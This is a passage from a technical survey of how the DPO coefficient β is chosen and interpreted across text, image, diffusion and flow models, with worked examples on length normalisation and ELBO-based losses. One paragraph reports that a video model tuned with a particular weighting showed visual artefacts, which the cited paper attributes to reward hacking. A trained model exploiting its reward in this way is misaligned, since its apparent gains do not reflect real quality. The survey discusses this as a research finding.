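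Wu and colleagues then adjusted β for each batch of training pairs, starting from 0.1. They raised it when the model already separated the preferred and rejected answers by more than a running average, and lowered it when the separation was smaller. They report win rate improvements of more than 10% on several model sizes. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) object in *MixDPO* that using any single β treats all labels as equally decisive, although people vary in how strongly they hold a preference. They replace β with a probability distribution whose average starts at about 0.1, and learn the distribution's shape while training the model. This raised their overall alignment score for Pythia-2.8B by 11.2 points, with the largest gains on data where preferences varied most in strength.

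In one machine translation study, the best β was well above 0.1. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) sampled eight translations of each sentence from BLOOMZ-mt, a 7.1-billion-parameter model. They ranked the translations by how closely each agreed with the others according to BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, and trained the model on pairs from the ranking. The table gives the results for Chinese to English. BLEU counts the words and phrases shared with a human translation, COMET is another learned measure, and higher scores are better on all three.

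| β | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.3 | 16.4 | 77.0 |
| 0.1 | 64.5 | 9.9 | 71.3 |
| 0.3 | 64.8 | 11.8 | 73.5 |
| 0.5 | 64.0 | 14.3 | 76.1 |
| 0.7 | 63.3 | 16.4 | 77.7 |
| 0.9 | 61.8 | 17.6 | 77.9 |

With β at 0.1, the model did well on the measure that had produced its training labels and much worse on the other two. Yang, Chen and colleagues noticed repetitive translations at low values of β and used 0.7 for their main experiments. The labels may explain part of this, because they came from a program that ranks the same translations in the same order every time. The labels therefore never disagree, and the data don't limit the reward gap between the preferred and rejected translations. Translated sentences are also shorter than most chat answers, which can separately affect which β works best.

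### Varied and collapsed reference models

The variance in the formula is the variance of the reward over the reference model's outputs, so the appropriate β also depends on where training starts. Suppose the same reward is used with two reference models, and its standard deviation is 1 over the first model's outputs and 0.1 over the second's. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy is 50 nats from the reference in the first case and 0.5 nats in the second.

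A reference model that has collapsed onto a few answers often gives the rewarded answer a low probability. In the yes-or-no example, β = 1 raised the probability of "yes" from 50% to 73%. If the reference model had said "yes" only 1% of the time, the same β and reward would raise it to 2.7%. Reaching 73% would take a β of 0.18 and a divergence of 2.8 nats, compared with 0.11 nats from an even split. Yuan, Lin and colleagues note that if the reference never produces an answer, no finite reward can raise its probability above zero.

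Outputs must differ in reward, not only in wording, for β to have much effect. If a model makes the same mistake in a hundred different phrasings, its rewards are almost constant, and changing β has little effect.

In DPO and IPO, a given preference requires the same shift in the log-probability ratio between two answers whatever the reference model, but the reference affects whether that shift is enough to make the preferred answer more probable. Suppose the reference makes the rejected answer 3,000 times as probable as the preferred one, a difference of 8 nats. IPO at β = 0.1 reduces this difference by 5 nats, so after perfect training the rejected answer is still 20 times as probable. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that the rejected answer stays more probable whenever the reference's bias towards it exceeds the IPO margin.

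In practice, the best β can also depend on the reference model. *Pre-DPO* (2025) replaces the usual reference with a "guiding" one, and generally needed a larger β than ordinary DPO. This may be because the policy doesn't have to move as far from a reference that already favours good answers.

### Recent sweeps across models and datasets

Several groups have tuned β for DPO on text, and their best values differ widely. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) tested six values from 0.001 to 0.1 on Llama models and Mistral 7B. The best values in four set-ups were 0.05, 0.01, 0.003 and 0.005. Ivison and colleagues tested 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 on Tülu 2 13B and found 0.01 best, although they used 0.05 for PPO on the same model. In theory, the two methods have the same optimum when β is the same, so the difference must come from the reward model or the training procedure.

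For notes on heart failure patients, *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025) tested 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 and reports that 0.05 was best, judged by how well the model predicted text. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found 0.2 best for deciding whether two sentences mean the same, but the choice made only a modest difference. Together with the 0.7 for translation, these values span a factor of more than 200, all for the same output type and the same loss.

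Most of these studies change the model, the data and the task together. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) varied model size and data separately. They trained five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, on the preference dataset Dolci-Instruct-DPO, then repeated the experiment from the same starting models with UltraFeedback. They tested each model with every combination of three learning rates and three values of β (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04), and scored the results on eleven benchmarks.

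The last column of the table shows how the best combination for Dolci performed on UltraFeedback. A loss of 0 means it was also the best of the nine there, and a loss of 1 means it was the worst.

| Model size | Best β on Dolci | Best β on UltraFeedback | Loss from transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 4B | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| 8B | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
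| 14B | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

On Dolci, the best β was the same for models that differ 23-fold in size, but switching datasets changed it by a factor of four for every model except the smallest. In a wider search with the 4B model on Dolci, the best and worst settings were 295 Elo points apart in chat quality, and the worst ones left the model below its starting point.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of β, because the best learning rate was also higher on UltraFeedback for the three largest models, and training lasted only 469 steps on that dataset, compared with 2,031 on Dolci. Mahadik and colleagues also ran each setting only once. Both 0.01 and 0.04 are at the edge of the range they tested, so the true optima may be further apart. The best β on Dolci was 0.01 for every model size, but it could differ between sizes if lower values were tested.

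## Response length and the number of dimensions

Preference datasets also differ in response length, which directly affects β. The log-ratios that express a preference are sums over tokens, so they tend to grow with length, even though a person's preference for one answer over another doesn't necessarily get stronger when both answers are twice as long.

Written out, the log-ratio of a response has one term per token:

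log( p(y|x) / q(y|x) ) = sum over t of log( p(y_t | x, y_<t) / q(y_t | x, y_<t) )

Here y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is everything before it. Averaging both sides over the trained model's own responses gives the chain rule for KL divergence. The KL of a whole response is the sum, over positions, of the average KL between the two models' next-token distributions. A steady divergence of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 6 nats over 300 tokens and 60 nats over 3,000.

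The entries of an image latent are continuous numbers, and the simplest distribution for them is a normal (Gaussian) one. Suppose the trained model draws an entry z from a normal distribution with mean m, and the reference model draws it from one with mean m₀ and the same standard deviation s. The log-ratio is

( (z − m₀)² − (z − m)² ) / (2s²)

Over the trained model's draws, (z − m)² averages s², and (z − m₀)² averages s² + (m − m₀)². The s² terms cancel, leaving

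KL = (m − m₀)² / (2s²)

This is half the square of the shift in standard deviations. If the entries are independent, their KL divergences add up, as they do for tokens.

### Sums and averages over tokens

A loss can add up the terms of a log-ratio (sum reduction) or average them (mean reduction). Take two responses of 300 tokens each, and suppose training has raised the preferred one's log-ratio above the rejected one's by an average of 0.02 nats per token. The summed gap is 6 nats. At β = 0.1 the preference logit is 0.6, so the model predicts that 65% of people prefer the first response. The averaged gap is only 0.02 nats, and β has to be 30 to give the same logit. In general,

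summed β = length-normalised β / number of tokens

With sum reduction and β at 0.1, a 73% preference requires a gap of 10 nats at any length. This gap averages 1 nat per token over a 10-token answer and 0.01 nats per token over a 1,000-token answer. A developer who moves from short answers to long ones without changing β therefore asks for a much smaller change at each token.

Under this rule, Limite 1B's β of 5 may be smaller than usual, although it looks fifty times larger. Prignano and colleagues trained the model on long reasoning traces, and the solutions in their earlier distillation data averaged a little under 5,000 tokens. If the preference pairs are about as long, a β of 5 corresponds to a summed β of about 0.001, a hundred times smaller than the usual value. A 73% preference would then require a gap of about 1,000 nats, although a run of only 140 updates may stop well short of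 that.

Limite's loss comes from Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), who called it LN-DPO in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on comparisons about safety and helpfulness, trying β from 0.01 to 0.5 for ordinary DPO and from 1.0 to 3.5 for LN-DPO. Their best LN-DPO model wrote answers of about 100 tokens. Dividing the LN-DPO range by that length gives an equivalent β of 0.01 to 0.035 for a loss that sums over tokens, which is at the bottom of the range they tried for ordinary DPO.

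*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) uses a length-normalised β of 0.5 for Qwen3.5-4B. Its data include requests to software tools that are only about 7.5 words long, or perhaps 10 tokens.

| Source | Length-normalised β | Approximate length in tokens | Equivalent summed β |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Ahrabian and colleagues | 1.0 to 3.5 | 100 | 0.01 to 0.035 |
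| Prignano and colleagues | 5 | 5,000 (from the distillation data) | 0.001 |

Limite has the largest coefficient before conversion and the smallest after it.

The conversion between a summed and a length-normalised β is exact only when all responses have the same length. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, match the two coefficients at the mean length, and caution that this doesn't make the KL penalties equal. If the mean is 300 tokens, a length-normalised β of 30 matches a summed β of 0.1 at that length, but is equivalent to 0.2 for a response of 150 tokens and about 0.067 for one of 450.

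### Length bias

When the two responses in a pair differ in length, sum reduction can produce a preference from length alone. Suppose the preferred response has 600 tokens, the rejected one has 150, and training has raised both log-ratios by 0.02 nats per token. The log-ratios are then 12 and 3 nats, so at β = 0.1 the logit is 0.9. The model therefore predicts a 71% preference for the longer response, even though both responses have the same log-ratio per token. If the shorter response is the preferred one, the logit is −0.9. With mean reduction, the logit is zero in both cases.

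The problem is worse without a reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, used the model's own log-probability as the reward, with no reference to subtract. If each token has a log-probability of about −1, a response of 600 tokens starts 450 nats behind one of 150. To rank a longer preferred response first, training has to inflate its probability enormously. Meng and colleagues therefore averaged the log-probability over tokens, and found that removing the average led to longer, lower-quality text. (DPO avoids this initial handicap because both log-ratios start at zero.)

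Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO, within the range that Ahrabian and colleagues tested for LN-DPO. But SimPO's β only scales the reward. It can't be a penalty per nat of divergence from a reference model, because the loss doesn't contain one. SimPO relies on a small learning rate and varied data to keep the model close to where it started.

Averaging has since spread to released models, such as those in the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), but the evidence that it improves DPO is mixed. In experiments by Ahrabian and colleagues, the best LN-DPO and DPO models scored almost the same. LN-DPO's answers were 16% shorter, and its KL divergence from the starting model was 26% lower (about 41 nats versus 55). Much of that reduction comes from the shorter answers, since the divergence per token was only about 12% lower.

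Khorasani and colleagues made a closer comparison by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two losses, one that summed the log-ratios and one that averaged them. Both losses required a larger reward gap where annotators had expressed a stronger preference. The summed version won 58.1% of comparisons against ordinary DPO on one set of prompts and 54.8% on a larger set, while the averaged version won 62.0% and 56.6%. The differences between the two versions are small enough to be due to chance.

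*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) found that averaging over tokens significantly lowered scores on two chat benchmarks, even with β raised to 2.0 to compensate. The paper attributes the drop to the averaged loss maximising reward per token at the expense of total reward. However, for a 300-token response, a β of 2.0 with averaging is equivalent to a β of only 0.007 with summing, so the weaker penalty may also have contributed.

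Averaging also does not guarantee that responses keep their length. After the DPO stage, Limite scored higher on all seven mathematics benchmarks with a limit of 128,000 tokens, but lower on four of them with a limit of 64,000. This suggests that its solutions had become longer and more of them reached the lower limit, although the two evaluations also differed in other settings.

Long responses make summed log-ratios noisier as well as larger. If the token terms vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, their sum has a standard deviation of 9 nats over 300 tokens and 27 nats over 3,000. *AdaDPO* (2026) adjusts β for each pair according to the ratios of the models' probabilities. Small differences per token added up to ratios that often hit the method's upper limit, and a variant uses averages instead of sums.

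### The unit of feedback

Token counts are separate from the number of judgements that a preference label represents. Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, distinguish a response's token length from its feedback length, the number of units that the loss compares. Ordinary DPO has a feedback length of one, however many tokens the response contains. Their method, ADPO, divides both responses into parts and adds up a separate loss for each pair of parts:

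loss = − sum over i of log σ( β × gap_i )

where gap_i is the log-ratio gap for part i.

In the example of 300 tokens and 0.02 nats per token, DPO at β = 0.1 has one logit of 0.6, which predicts a preference of about 65%. If every token is its own unit, ADPO has 300 logits of 0.002, each predicting a preference of 50.05%. Reaching 65% in every unit would take about 6 nats per token, or 1,800 nats in total. The same β can therefore allow much more total movement when the units are smaller.

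The two losses nevertheless start with the same gradient. At a gap of zero, each unit in ADPO contributes β/2 times the gradient of its own gap, and these contributions add up to β/2 times the gradient of the total gap, as in DPO. DPO's gradient then fades as the total gap grows, while each unit's gradient in ADPO fades only when that unit's own gap becomes just as large.

With β at 1.0, splitting each response into 256 parts raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 64.4% to 68.1%, while splitting it into two did not improve accuracy (64.3%). Oi and colleagues also tried β values of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 on four models. ADPO's best β was lower than DPO's for two models, the same for one and higher for the other, so finer feedback didn't shift the best β consistently in this range.

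The reason the finer units help is not obvious. The labels in these experiments apply to whole answers, and the 40th part of one solution may be unrelated to the 40th part of another. Part of the benefit may come from the gradient fading more slowly, which a lower β can also achieve in DPO.

### Resolution, channels and tokenizers

Image latents usually contain far more numbers than a text response has tokens. Stable Diffusion 1.5 compresses a 512 × 512 pixel image into a latent with 4 channels of 64 × 64 numbers. SDXL compresses a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image into 4 channels of 128 × 128, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium uses 16 channels at the same resolution.

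Suppose training shifts every entry by 0.01 standard deviations, which is hard to notice in any single entry. Each entry then contributes 0.01²/2 = 0.00005 nats by the Gaussian formula. The table gives the total for independent entries, and the coefficient under mean reduction that matches a β of 0.1 under sum reduction.

| Latent | Entries | KL for the shift (nats) | Mean-reduction β equal to a summed 0.1 |
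|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 64 × 64 | 16,384 | 0.8 | 1,638 |
| 4 × 128 × 128 | 65,536 | 3.3 | 6,554 |
| 16 × 128 × 128 | 262,144 | 13.1 | 26,214 |

Under sum reduction, doubling the height and width quadruples the penalty for the same shift per entry, and so does going from 4 channels to 16. To keep the penalty constant, a developer has to divide β by four each time. Under mean reduction, the penalty for that shift doesn't change and β can stay the same, but the penalty per nat of total KL falls by a factor of four each time.

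A coefficient in the thousands can therefore impose the same penalty per nat as a coefficient of 0.1. Published diffusion coefficients are similar, which suggests that they might be explained the same way, but they multiply denoising errors, so interpreting them requires a separate conversion.

The number of entries also overstates how many independent dimensions a picture has, because neighbouring entries tend to vary together. For two entries with correlation ρ that both shift by δ standard deviations in the same direction, the KL is

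δ² / (1 + ρ)

When both entries shift by δ in the same direction, the KL is δ² at ρ = 0, twice the KL for shifting one entry. At ρ = 0.9 it is 0.53δ², barely more than for one entry. A uniform change in brightness may therefore produce a much smaller KL than the table implies. If the two entries shift in opposite directions, however, the KL is δ² / (1 − ρ), which is 10δ² at ρ = 0.9, so changes that break the usual pattern of a picture produce a large KL.

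For image models that use tokens, the tokenizer determines the length. If each token covers 16 × 16 pixels, a 256 × 256 picture has 256 tokens and a 512 × 512 picture has 1,024. At 0.02 nats per token, the KL is about 5 nats for the smaller picture and about 20 for the larger.

Changing a text tokenizer can change the token count without changing the distribution over text. Suppose a response has 300 tokens and a summed log-ratio of 6 nats, and a finer tokenizer splits the same text into 450 tokens. If both models still give the text the same probability, the sum is still 6 nats, but the average falls from 0.020 to 0.013 nats per token. The length-normalised β then has to rise from 30 to 45 to keep the logit at 0.6. Total KL depends only on the two distributions, while KL per token also depends on the tokenizer. This invariance of total KL doesn't hold exactly for images, because different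 image tokenizers discard different details.

### Dividing by the number of dimensions

Dividing every divergence by the number of tokens or latent entries seems an easy way to make β comparable. If all outputs have the same size, it changes nothing except the label on β. With n dimensions,

average of r(x, y) − β · KL/n

is the usual objective with a coefficient of β/n, and the same model is optimal. This covers most image training at a single resolution. A loss that divides the reward by n as well, as LlamaGen's does, doesn't even change the label.

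When lengths vary, the division changes which model is optimal. At the usual optimum, two outputs with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the reference model. If the averaged log-ratios fit the preferences exactly, as LN-DPO tries to make them, the solution is instead

p(y|x) = q(y|x) · exp( |y| · (r(x, y) − c) / β )

where |y| is the number of tokens and c is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Length now multiplies the reward. Among equally good answers with rewards above c, the longer ones gain more probability, and among equally poor ones below c, the longer ones lose more.

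For example, suppose a reference model gives three answers equal probability. Two are good, with a reward of 1 and lengths of 150 and 600 tokens. The third is bad, with a reward of 0 and a length of 300 tokens. The table compares the optimum under total KL with the optimum under averaged KL, using a β of 1 for the total and 300 for the average so that the two penalties match at 300 tokens.

| Answer | Reference | Total KL | Length-normalised |
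|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 150 tokens | 33% | 42% | 37% |
| Good, 600 tokens | 33% | 42% | 49% |
| Bad, 300 tokens | 33% | 16% | 15% |

Both versions fit the same preferences, including indifference between the two good answers, but the averaged version makes the long answer noticeably more probable than the short one. In effect, it subtracts 2 units of reward per nat for the short answer and 0.5 for the long one.

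Putting the per-token average directly into the reinforcement learning objective causes a different problem. Suppose the reward is constant, and the reference model gives equal probability to an answer of 100 tokens and one of 300. Total KL is lowest when the model stays at the reference, but the average of each answer's log-ratio divided by its length is lowest when the model gives the long answer a probability of 71%. The short answer's log-ratio is then negative, and dividing by length gives it three times as much weight per nat as the long answer's, so the penalty falls slightly below zero. The objective therefore slightly favours drifting towards longer text, even though both answers have the same reward.

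Dividing by one fixed number, such as the dataset's mean length or the size of a standard latent, avoids both distortions. It keeps the optimum derived from total KL and gives a figure per token or per entry that is easier to compare across models. But 0.02 nats per text token and 0.00005 nats per latent entry may not be equally large changes, so the same normalised β could still constrain one kind of output more than another.

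## How diffusion and flow models replace the likelihood

Most diffusion coefficients multiply denoising errors, so comparing them with a β for text requires knowing how many nats one unit of error corresponds to. This conversion comes from the derivation of Diffusion-DPO, which Bram Wallace and colleagues published in 2024 to bring DPO to diffusion models. The derivation replaces the log-ratio in several steps, and these steps change what β means. The version below combines restatements by Li and colleagues and by Lai and colleagues.

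### From pictures to denoising paths

Here y_0 is a finished picture or its latent, y_T is the pure noise it started from, and y_1 to y_(T−1) are the partly noisy versions in between. T is the number of steps, often 1,000. As before, p is the model in training and q is the reference model, and the formulas leave out the prompt.

Although the probability of a picture is infeasible to compute, the probability of a single path is easy, because it is a product of one factor per step. Both models start from the same distribution of noise, so that factor cancels in the ratio:

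log( p(path) / q(path) ) = sum over t of log( p(y_(t−1) | y_t) / q(y_(t−1) | y_t) )

This has the same form as the sum over tokens for text. Diffusion-DPO therefore penalises the KL divergence between the two models' paths instead of the divergence between their pictures. By the chain rule, the path divergence equals the picture divergence plus the average divergence between the paths the two models take to the same picture. This last term is never negative, so the path divergence is an upper bound on the picture divergence. β now sets the penalty per nat of path divergence, so a model is penalised for changing its path to a picture even if it still produces every picture as often as before.

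DPO's formula then gives a picture's reward as β times the path log-ratio, averaged over the paths by which the model in training could have produced that picture, plus a constant. The constant cancels when the two pictures in a pair are compared.

Paths that end at a given picture are hard to obtain, because generation starts from noise and steering it to a chosen picture takes a lot of computation. Lai and colleagues note that the distribution of such paths generally has no closed form, and that it shifts as the model trains, which makes the gradients noisy.

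Diffusion-DPO uses the forward process instead, which simply adds noise to the training picture:

y_t = k_t · y_0 + s_t · ε

Here ε is random noise with a variance of 1 in every entry, and as t grows, k_t decreases and s_t increases. These paths take very little computation to make, but they match the paths the model generates only if the model reverses the noising process perfectly. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes D3PO, a variant that takes the noisy latents from the model's own generation process.

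With paths from the forward process, the average path log-ratio is the trained model's ELBO minus the reference model's ELBO.

### One random step

The sum still has T terms, so evaluating it would mean running both networks about 1,000 times for each picture. But a sum of T terms is T times their average, so training can pick one step at random and multiply its term by T. Write d_t for the preferred picture's term at step t minus the rejected picture's term. The DPO loss for the pair would be

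−log σ( β · sum over t of d_t )

and Diffusion-DPO minimises

average over t of −log σ( β · T · d_t )

The function −log σ is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the second, single-step loss is never smaller than the first, and the two are equal only when every step contributes the same amount. The difference can be large. If there are two steps, with β · d_t equal to 3 at one and −1 at the other, the total logit is 2 and the first loss is 0.13. The single-step logits are 6 and −2, with losses of 0.002 and 2.13, which average 1.06.

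After this change, the loss multiplies one step's contribution by β · T, where the factor T treats every other step as if it were like this one, and applies the logistic function to each step separately. A step that contradicts the label therefore keeps producing a strong gradient even when the rest of the path agrees with the label, whereas in DPO for text, the gradient from a pair shrinks once the pair's total gap is large.

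A label also describes only the finished picture, not the noisy intermediate versions of it. *Rethinking DPO style Diffusion Aligning Frameworks* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing methods make biased estimates of the rewards for these intermediate versions, and so sometimes rank them in the wrong order.

### From Gaussian steps to denoising errors

At each step, the model draws y_(t−1) from a normal distribution. The network determines its mean, and its variance, g_t², is the variance of the noise that the forward process adds at that step. Given both y_t and the original picture, the forward process also has a normal distribution for y_(t−1), which the derivation treats as having the same variance. Call it f. The average log-ratio over draws from f is

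KL(f ‖ q) − KL(f ‖ p)

As for latent entries, each KL divergence is the squared difference in means over twice the variance. If the network predicts the noise as ε_p when the true noise is ε, the means differ by (g_t² / s_t) · (ε_p − ε). Therefore

KL(f ‖ p) = w_t · ‖ε − ε_p‖², with w_t = g_t² / (2 · s_t²)

The double bars mean that the squared errors are added over every entry of the latent. The weight w_t is the exchange rate between errors and nats at step t. Putting the four KL terms for the two pictures and two models into the loss gives

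loss = −log σ( −β · T · w_t · error gap )

As before, the error gap is negative when training has favoured the preferred picture.

Up to this point the weights follow from the probability model. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL use 1,000 steps, with g_t² rising from 0.00085 to 0.012 and its square root rising along a straight line. This schedule gives the following weights:

| Step | Noise variance, s_t² | Weight, w_t |
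|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00085 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.0087 | 0.051 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.0066 |
| 400 | 0.57 | 0.0033 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.0060 |

The first 100 steps, where the picture is still nearly clean, carry about 42% of the total weight.

Developers commonly replace w_t with a constant, according to *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026). Li and colleagues fold this constant, λ, into their scaled coefficient, β̄ = β · T · λ, so the loss contains just β̄ times the error gap.

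Once the weight is constant, no single β corresponds to β̄. The implied value at step t is β̄ / (T · w_t), which is about 150 times smaller at step 1 than at step 400. Compared with the ELBO, constant weighting gives much less influence to errors in nearly clean pictures and more to errors in noisier ones, which roughly shifts the emphasis from fine texture to composition. Developers have a practical reason to use it, because dropping the weights in ordinary diffusion training improves the pictures, but β̄ is then no longer a penalty per nat.

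### Flow matching and the prediction target

Rectified flow, the form of flow matching in Stable Diffusion 3, mixes picture and noise along a straight line:

y_t = (1 − t) · y_0 + t · ε

Here t runs from 0 for the picture to 1 for pure noise, and the network learns to predict the velocity v = ε − y_0. Generation adds no randomness, so each point determines the next one exactly. If two models predict different velocities at the same point, they move to different next points, so the log-ratio for that step is undefined.

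Li and colleagues get around this by replacing the deterministic process with a random one. It adds noise with variance g² per unit of time, and adjusts the direction of movement so that the noisy pictures have the same distribution at every t. Each short step is then normally distributed, and the argument for diffusion goes through with velocity errors in place of noise errors. If the path has T steps of length 1/T, the factor T cancels against the length of the step, and the weight on the squared velocity error is

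W(t) = ( 1 + g² · (1 − t) / (2t) )² / (2g²)

(Li and colleagues give each step a length of one, so their formula keeps the T.)

This weight depends on g, which the flow model itself doesn't specify. Halfway along the path, at t = 0.5, W is 1 when g² is 2, about 1.6 when g² is 0.5, and 5.5 when g² is 0.1. With an exact velocity, all three processes generate the same distribution of pictures, but the same velocity error contributes 5.5 times as many nats when g² is 0.1 as when it is 2. W is smallest when g² equals 2t/(1 − t), the rate at which the forward process adds noise, where W is (1 − t)/t. It grows without limit as g² approaches zero. A β for flow matching therefore has no definite value in nats until someone chooses g.

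*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) takes a shorter route, starting from the Diffusion-DPO loss with constant weighting and rewriting the noise error as a velocity error. Substituting y_0 = ε − v into the straight-line formula gives ε = y_t + (1 − t) · v. Since y_t is known, an error in the velocity produces an error in the noise that is (1 − t) times as large, and so

‖ε − ε_p‖² = (1 − t)² · ‖v − v_p‖²

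A constant β on noise errors therefore becomes β · (1 − t)² on velocity errors. The table compares this weight with a constant weight on velocity errors and with the lowest weight the ELBO allows.

| t | Lowest ELBO weight | Constant weight on noise errors | Constant weight on velocity errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1 |

All three columns give weights on the velocity error. Switching the prediction target from noise to velocity while keeping β constant therefore changes the balance between noise levels. It multiplies the weight by 100 at t = 0.9 but by only 1.2 at t = 0.1.

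*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* compared a constant β with β · (1 − t)² on a rectified-flow video model. The same reward model, VideoReward, labelled the training pairs and scored the results. Training gave equal weight to visual quality, motion and agreement with the prompt. On one set of prompts, the model trained with β · (1 − t)² beat the original model on agreement with the prompt 28% of the time, compared with 68% for the model trained with a constant β. The β · (1 − t)² model did better on motion, at 91% against 81%, but its videos had visible artefacts, which the paper attributes to reward hacking.

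The constant version also has a larger coefficient overall, because (1 − t)² averages one third. That probably doesn't explain the result, since the constant version did better at every β in a separate comparison on prompt agreement. The factor that makes β vanish at high noise also multiplies the gradient, so the model learns very little from those steps. This makes less convincing the paper's explanation that training concentrates on alignment at high noise because the model can move further from the reference there.

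Some later work does not specify the timestep weighting. *GenRM-Flow* (2026) uses the velocity error of a video model as a stand-in for negative log-likelihood, "up to a positive timestep weighting" and a constant. That may be enough for ranking videos, but a developer can't use it to work out how many nats of KL divergence a given β allows.

### The difference of two lower bounds

Even with the exact weights, the loss would contain a difference of ELBOs and not a log-ratio. Write G_p and G_q for the gaps between the two models' true log-likelihoods and their ELBOs on a given picture. Then

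ELBO_p − ELBO_q = log( p(y) / q(y) ) − ( G_p − G_q )

G_p − G_q can be positive or negative, so the difference between the two ELBOs is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the log-ratio. Suppose the true log-likelihoods are −100 for the trained model and −102 for the reference, so the log-ratio is 2 nats. If the gaps are 5 for the trained model and 1 for the reference, the ELBOs are −105 and −103, and their difference is −2. If the gaps are swapped, the difference is 6. A guaranteed lower bound on the log-ratio would require an upper bound on the reference model's log-likelihood.

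The DPO loss contains four ELBOs, two for each image, and each differs from the true log-likelihood by an unknown amount. Jensen's inequality guarantees that the final loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss when the paths are sampled from the model's own distribution. The forward process only approximates that distribution, so the final loss may be smaller than the DPO loss.

At the start of training the two models are identical, so the gaps between their ELBOs and true likelihoods cancel exactly. *DiPOD* (Jiang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) argues that the ELBO is a good guide for the first updates, because pretraining has made the gap small and fairly insensitive to small changes in the network. The gap can grow as training continues. The problem is worst for outputs that training is meant to make less likely, because a model can lower their ELBO by widening the gap while their true likelihood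 hardly changes.

Jiang and colleagues studied reinforcement learning for diffusion language models and robot control, so their results don't directly measure what happens in DPO for images. But DPO also pushes down the ELBO of rejected outputs and has the same loophole. Jiang and colleagues added a term that raises the ELBO of the model's own recent outputs, which made training more stable and increased rewards.

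*Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) points out that training can also widen the error gap without improving the preferred picture. If the error rises by 0.001 on the preferred picture and by 0.003 on the rejected one, the error gap is −0.002 and the loss falls, even though the model has become worse at denoising both.

One nat of ELBO difference can therefore correspond to more or less than one nat of log-ratio, and this conversion rate can drift during training. Wang and colleagues allow for this in their theory by assuming that the improvement in denoising error equals the log-ratio times an unknown positive number, η. Their bound on the KL divergence is inversely proportional to η, so it shows how the divergence depends on their settings but doesn't give its size in nats.

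### DSPO and DMPO

Zhu, Xiao and Honavar (2025), in *DSPO*, object that Diffusion-DPO minimises an estimate of the DPO loss, and that this objective differs from the one used in pretraining. Pretraining teaches the network the score, the direction in which a noisy picture should change to become more probable. DSPO, which stands for direct score preference optimization, keeps that task but adds to the target the direction that makes people more likely to prefer the picture. For the preferred picture, its loss is

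‖ (ε_p − ε) − β · (1 − σ(r_a − r_b)) · (ε_p − ε_q) ‖²

where ε_q is the reference model's prediction, and r_a and r_b are β times the two pictures' weighted improvements in denoising error. While the model doesn't yet separate the pair, the second term pushes its prediction away from the reference model's. Once it does, that term fades and leaves ordinary denoising of the preferred picture. Here β sets both the scale of the reward and the size of the push, so a value tuned for Diffusion-DPO has no reason to suit DSPO.

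Zhu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic v2, a large set of human choices between pictures, and counted how often each trained model beat the original on automatic preference scores. DSPO won 73.6% of the time on PickScore and 84.8% on HPS, against 71.6% and 70.2% for Diffusion-DPO. However, fine-tuning on the preferred pictures alone reached 84.2% on HPS, so most of DSPO's improvement on that score may come from the denoising part of the loss rather than from avoiding the bound. On SDXL, DSPO did slightly worse than Diffusion-DPO on PickScore (74.0% against 75.2%) and better on HPS (80.0% against 76.2%). DSPO still uses some of the approximations, since it computes its rewards from denoising errors at single steps and drops the time-dependent weights.

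Another objection concerns the direction of the divergence. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extends the Diffusion-DPO loss from pairs to many pictures drawn from the reference model. It shows that the gradient of this extended loss matches that of a forward KL divergence, which averages over the ideal model's paths. The original penalised objective corresponds to the reverse KL, which averages over the trained model's own paths. Forward KL heavily penalises a model for missing pictures that the ideal model would produce, so a model that can't match the ideal exactly tries to cover all of them and also produces compromises between them. Reverse KL mainly penalises producing pictures that the ideal model would not.

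Both directions of the KL divergence have the same optimum if the network is flexible enough, so this objection doesn't change what β means in that case. If the network isn't flexible enough, the same β can lead to different models depending on the direction. The argument doesn't seem to depend on denoising, so it probably applies to DPO for text too.

Their method, DMPO, keeps the same estimated preference logit, u, but uses the loss

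σ(u) · log( σ(u) / (1 − α) ) + σ(−u) · log( σ(−u) / α )

where α is a small constant. The loss is lowest at u = log((1 − α)/α), which is 6.9 when α is 0.001. DMPO therefore has a finite target for a pair on which everyone agrees, whereas DPO keeps pushing. This could account for some of the difference between the two methods, separately from the direction of the KL.

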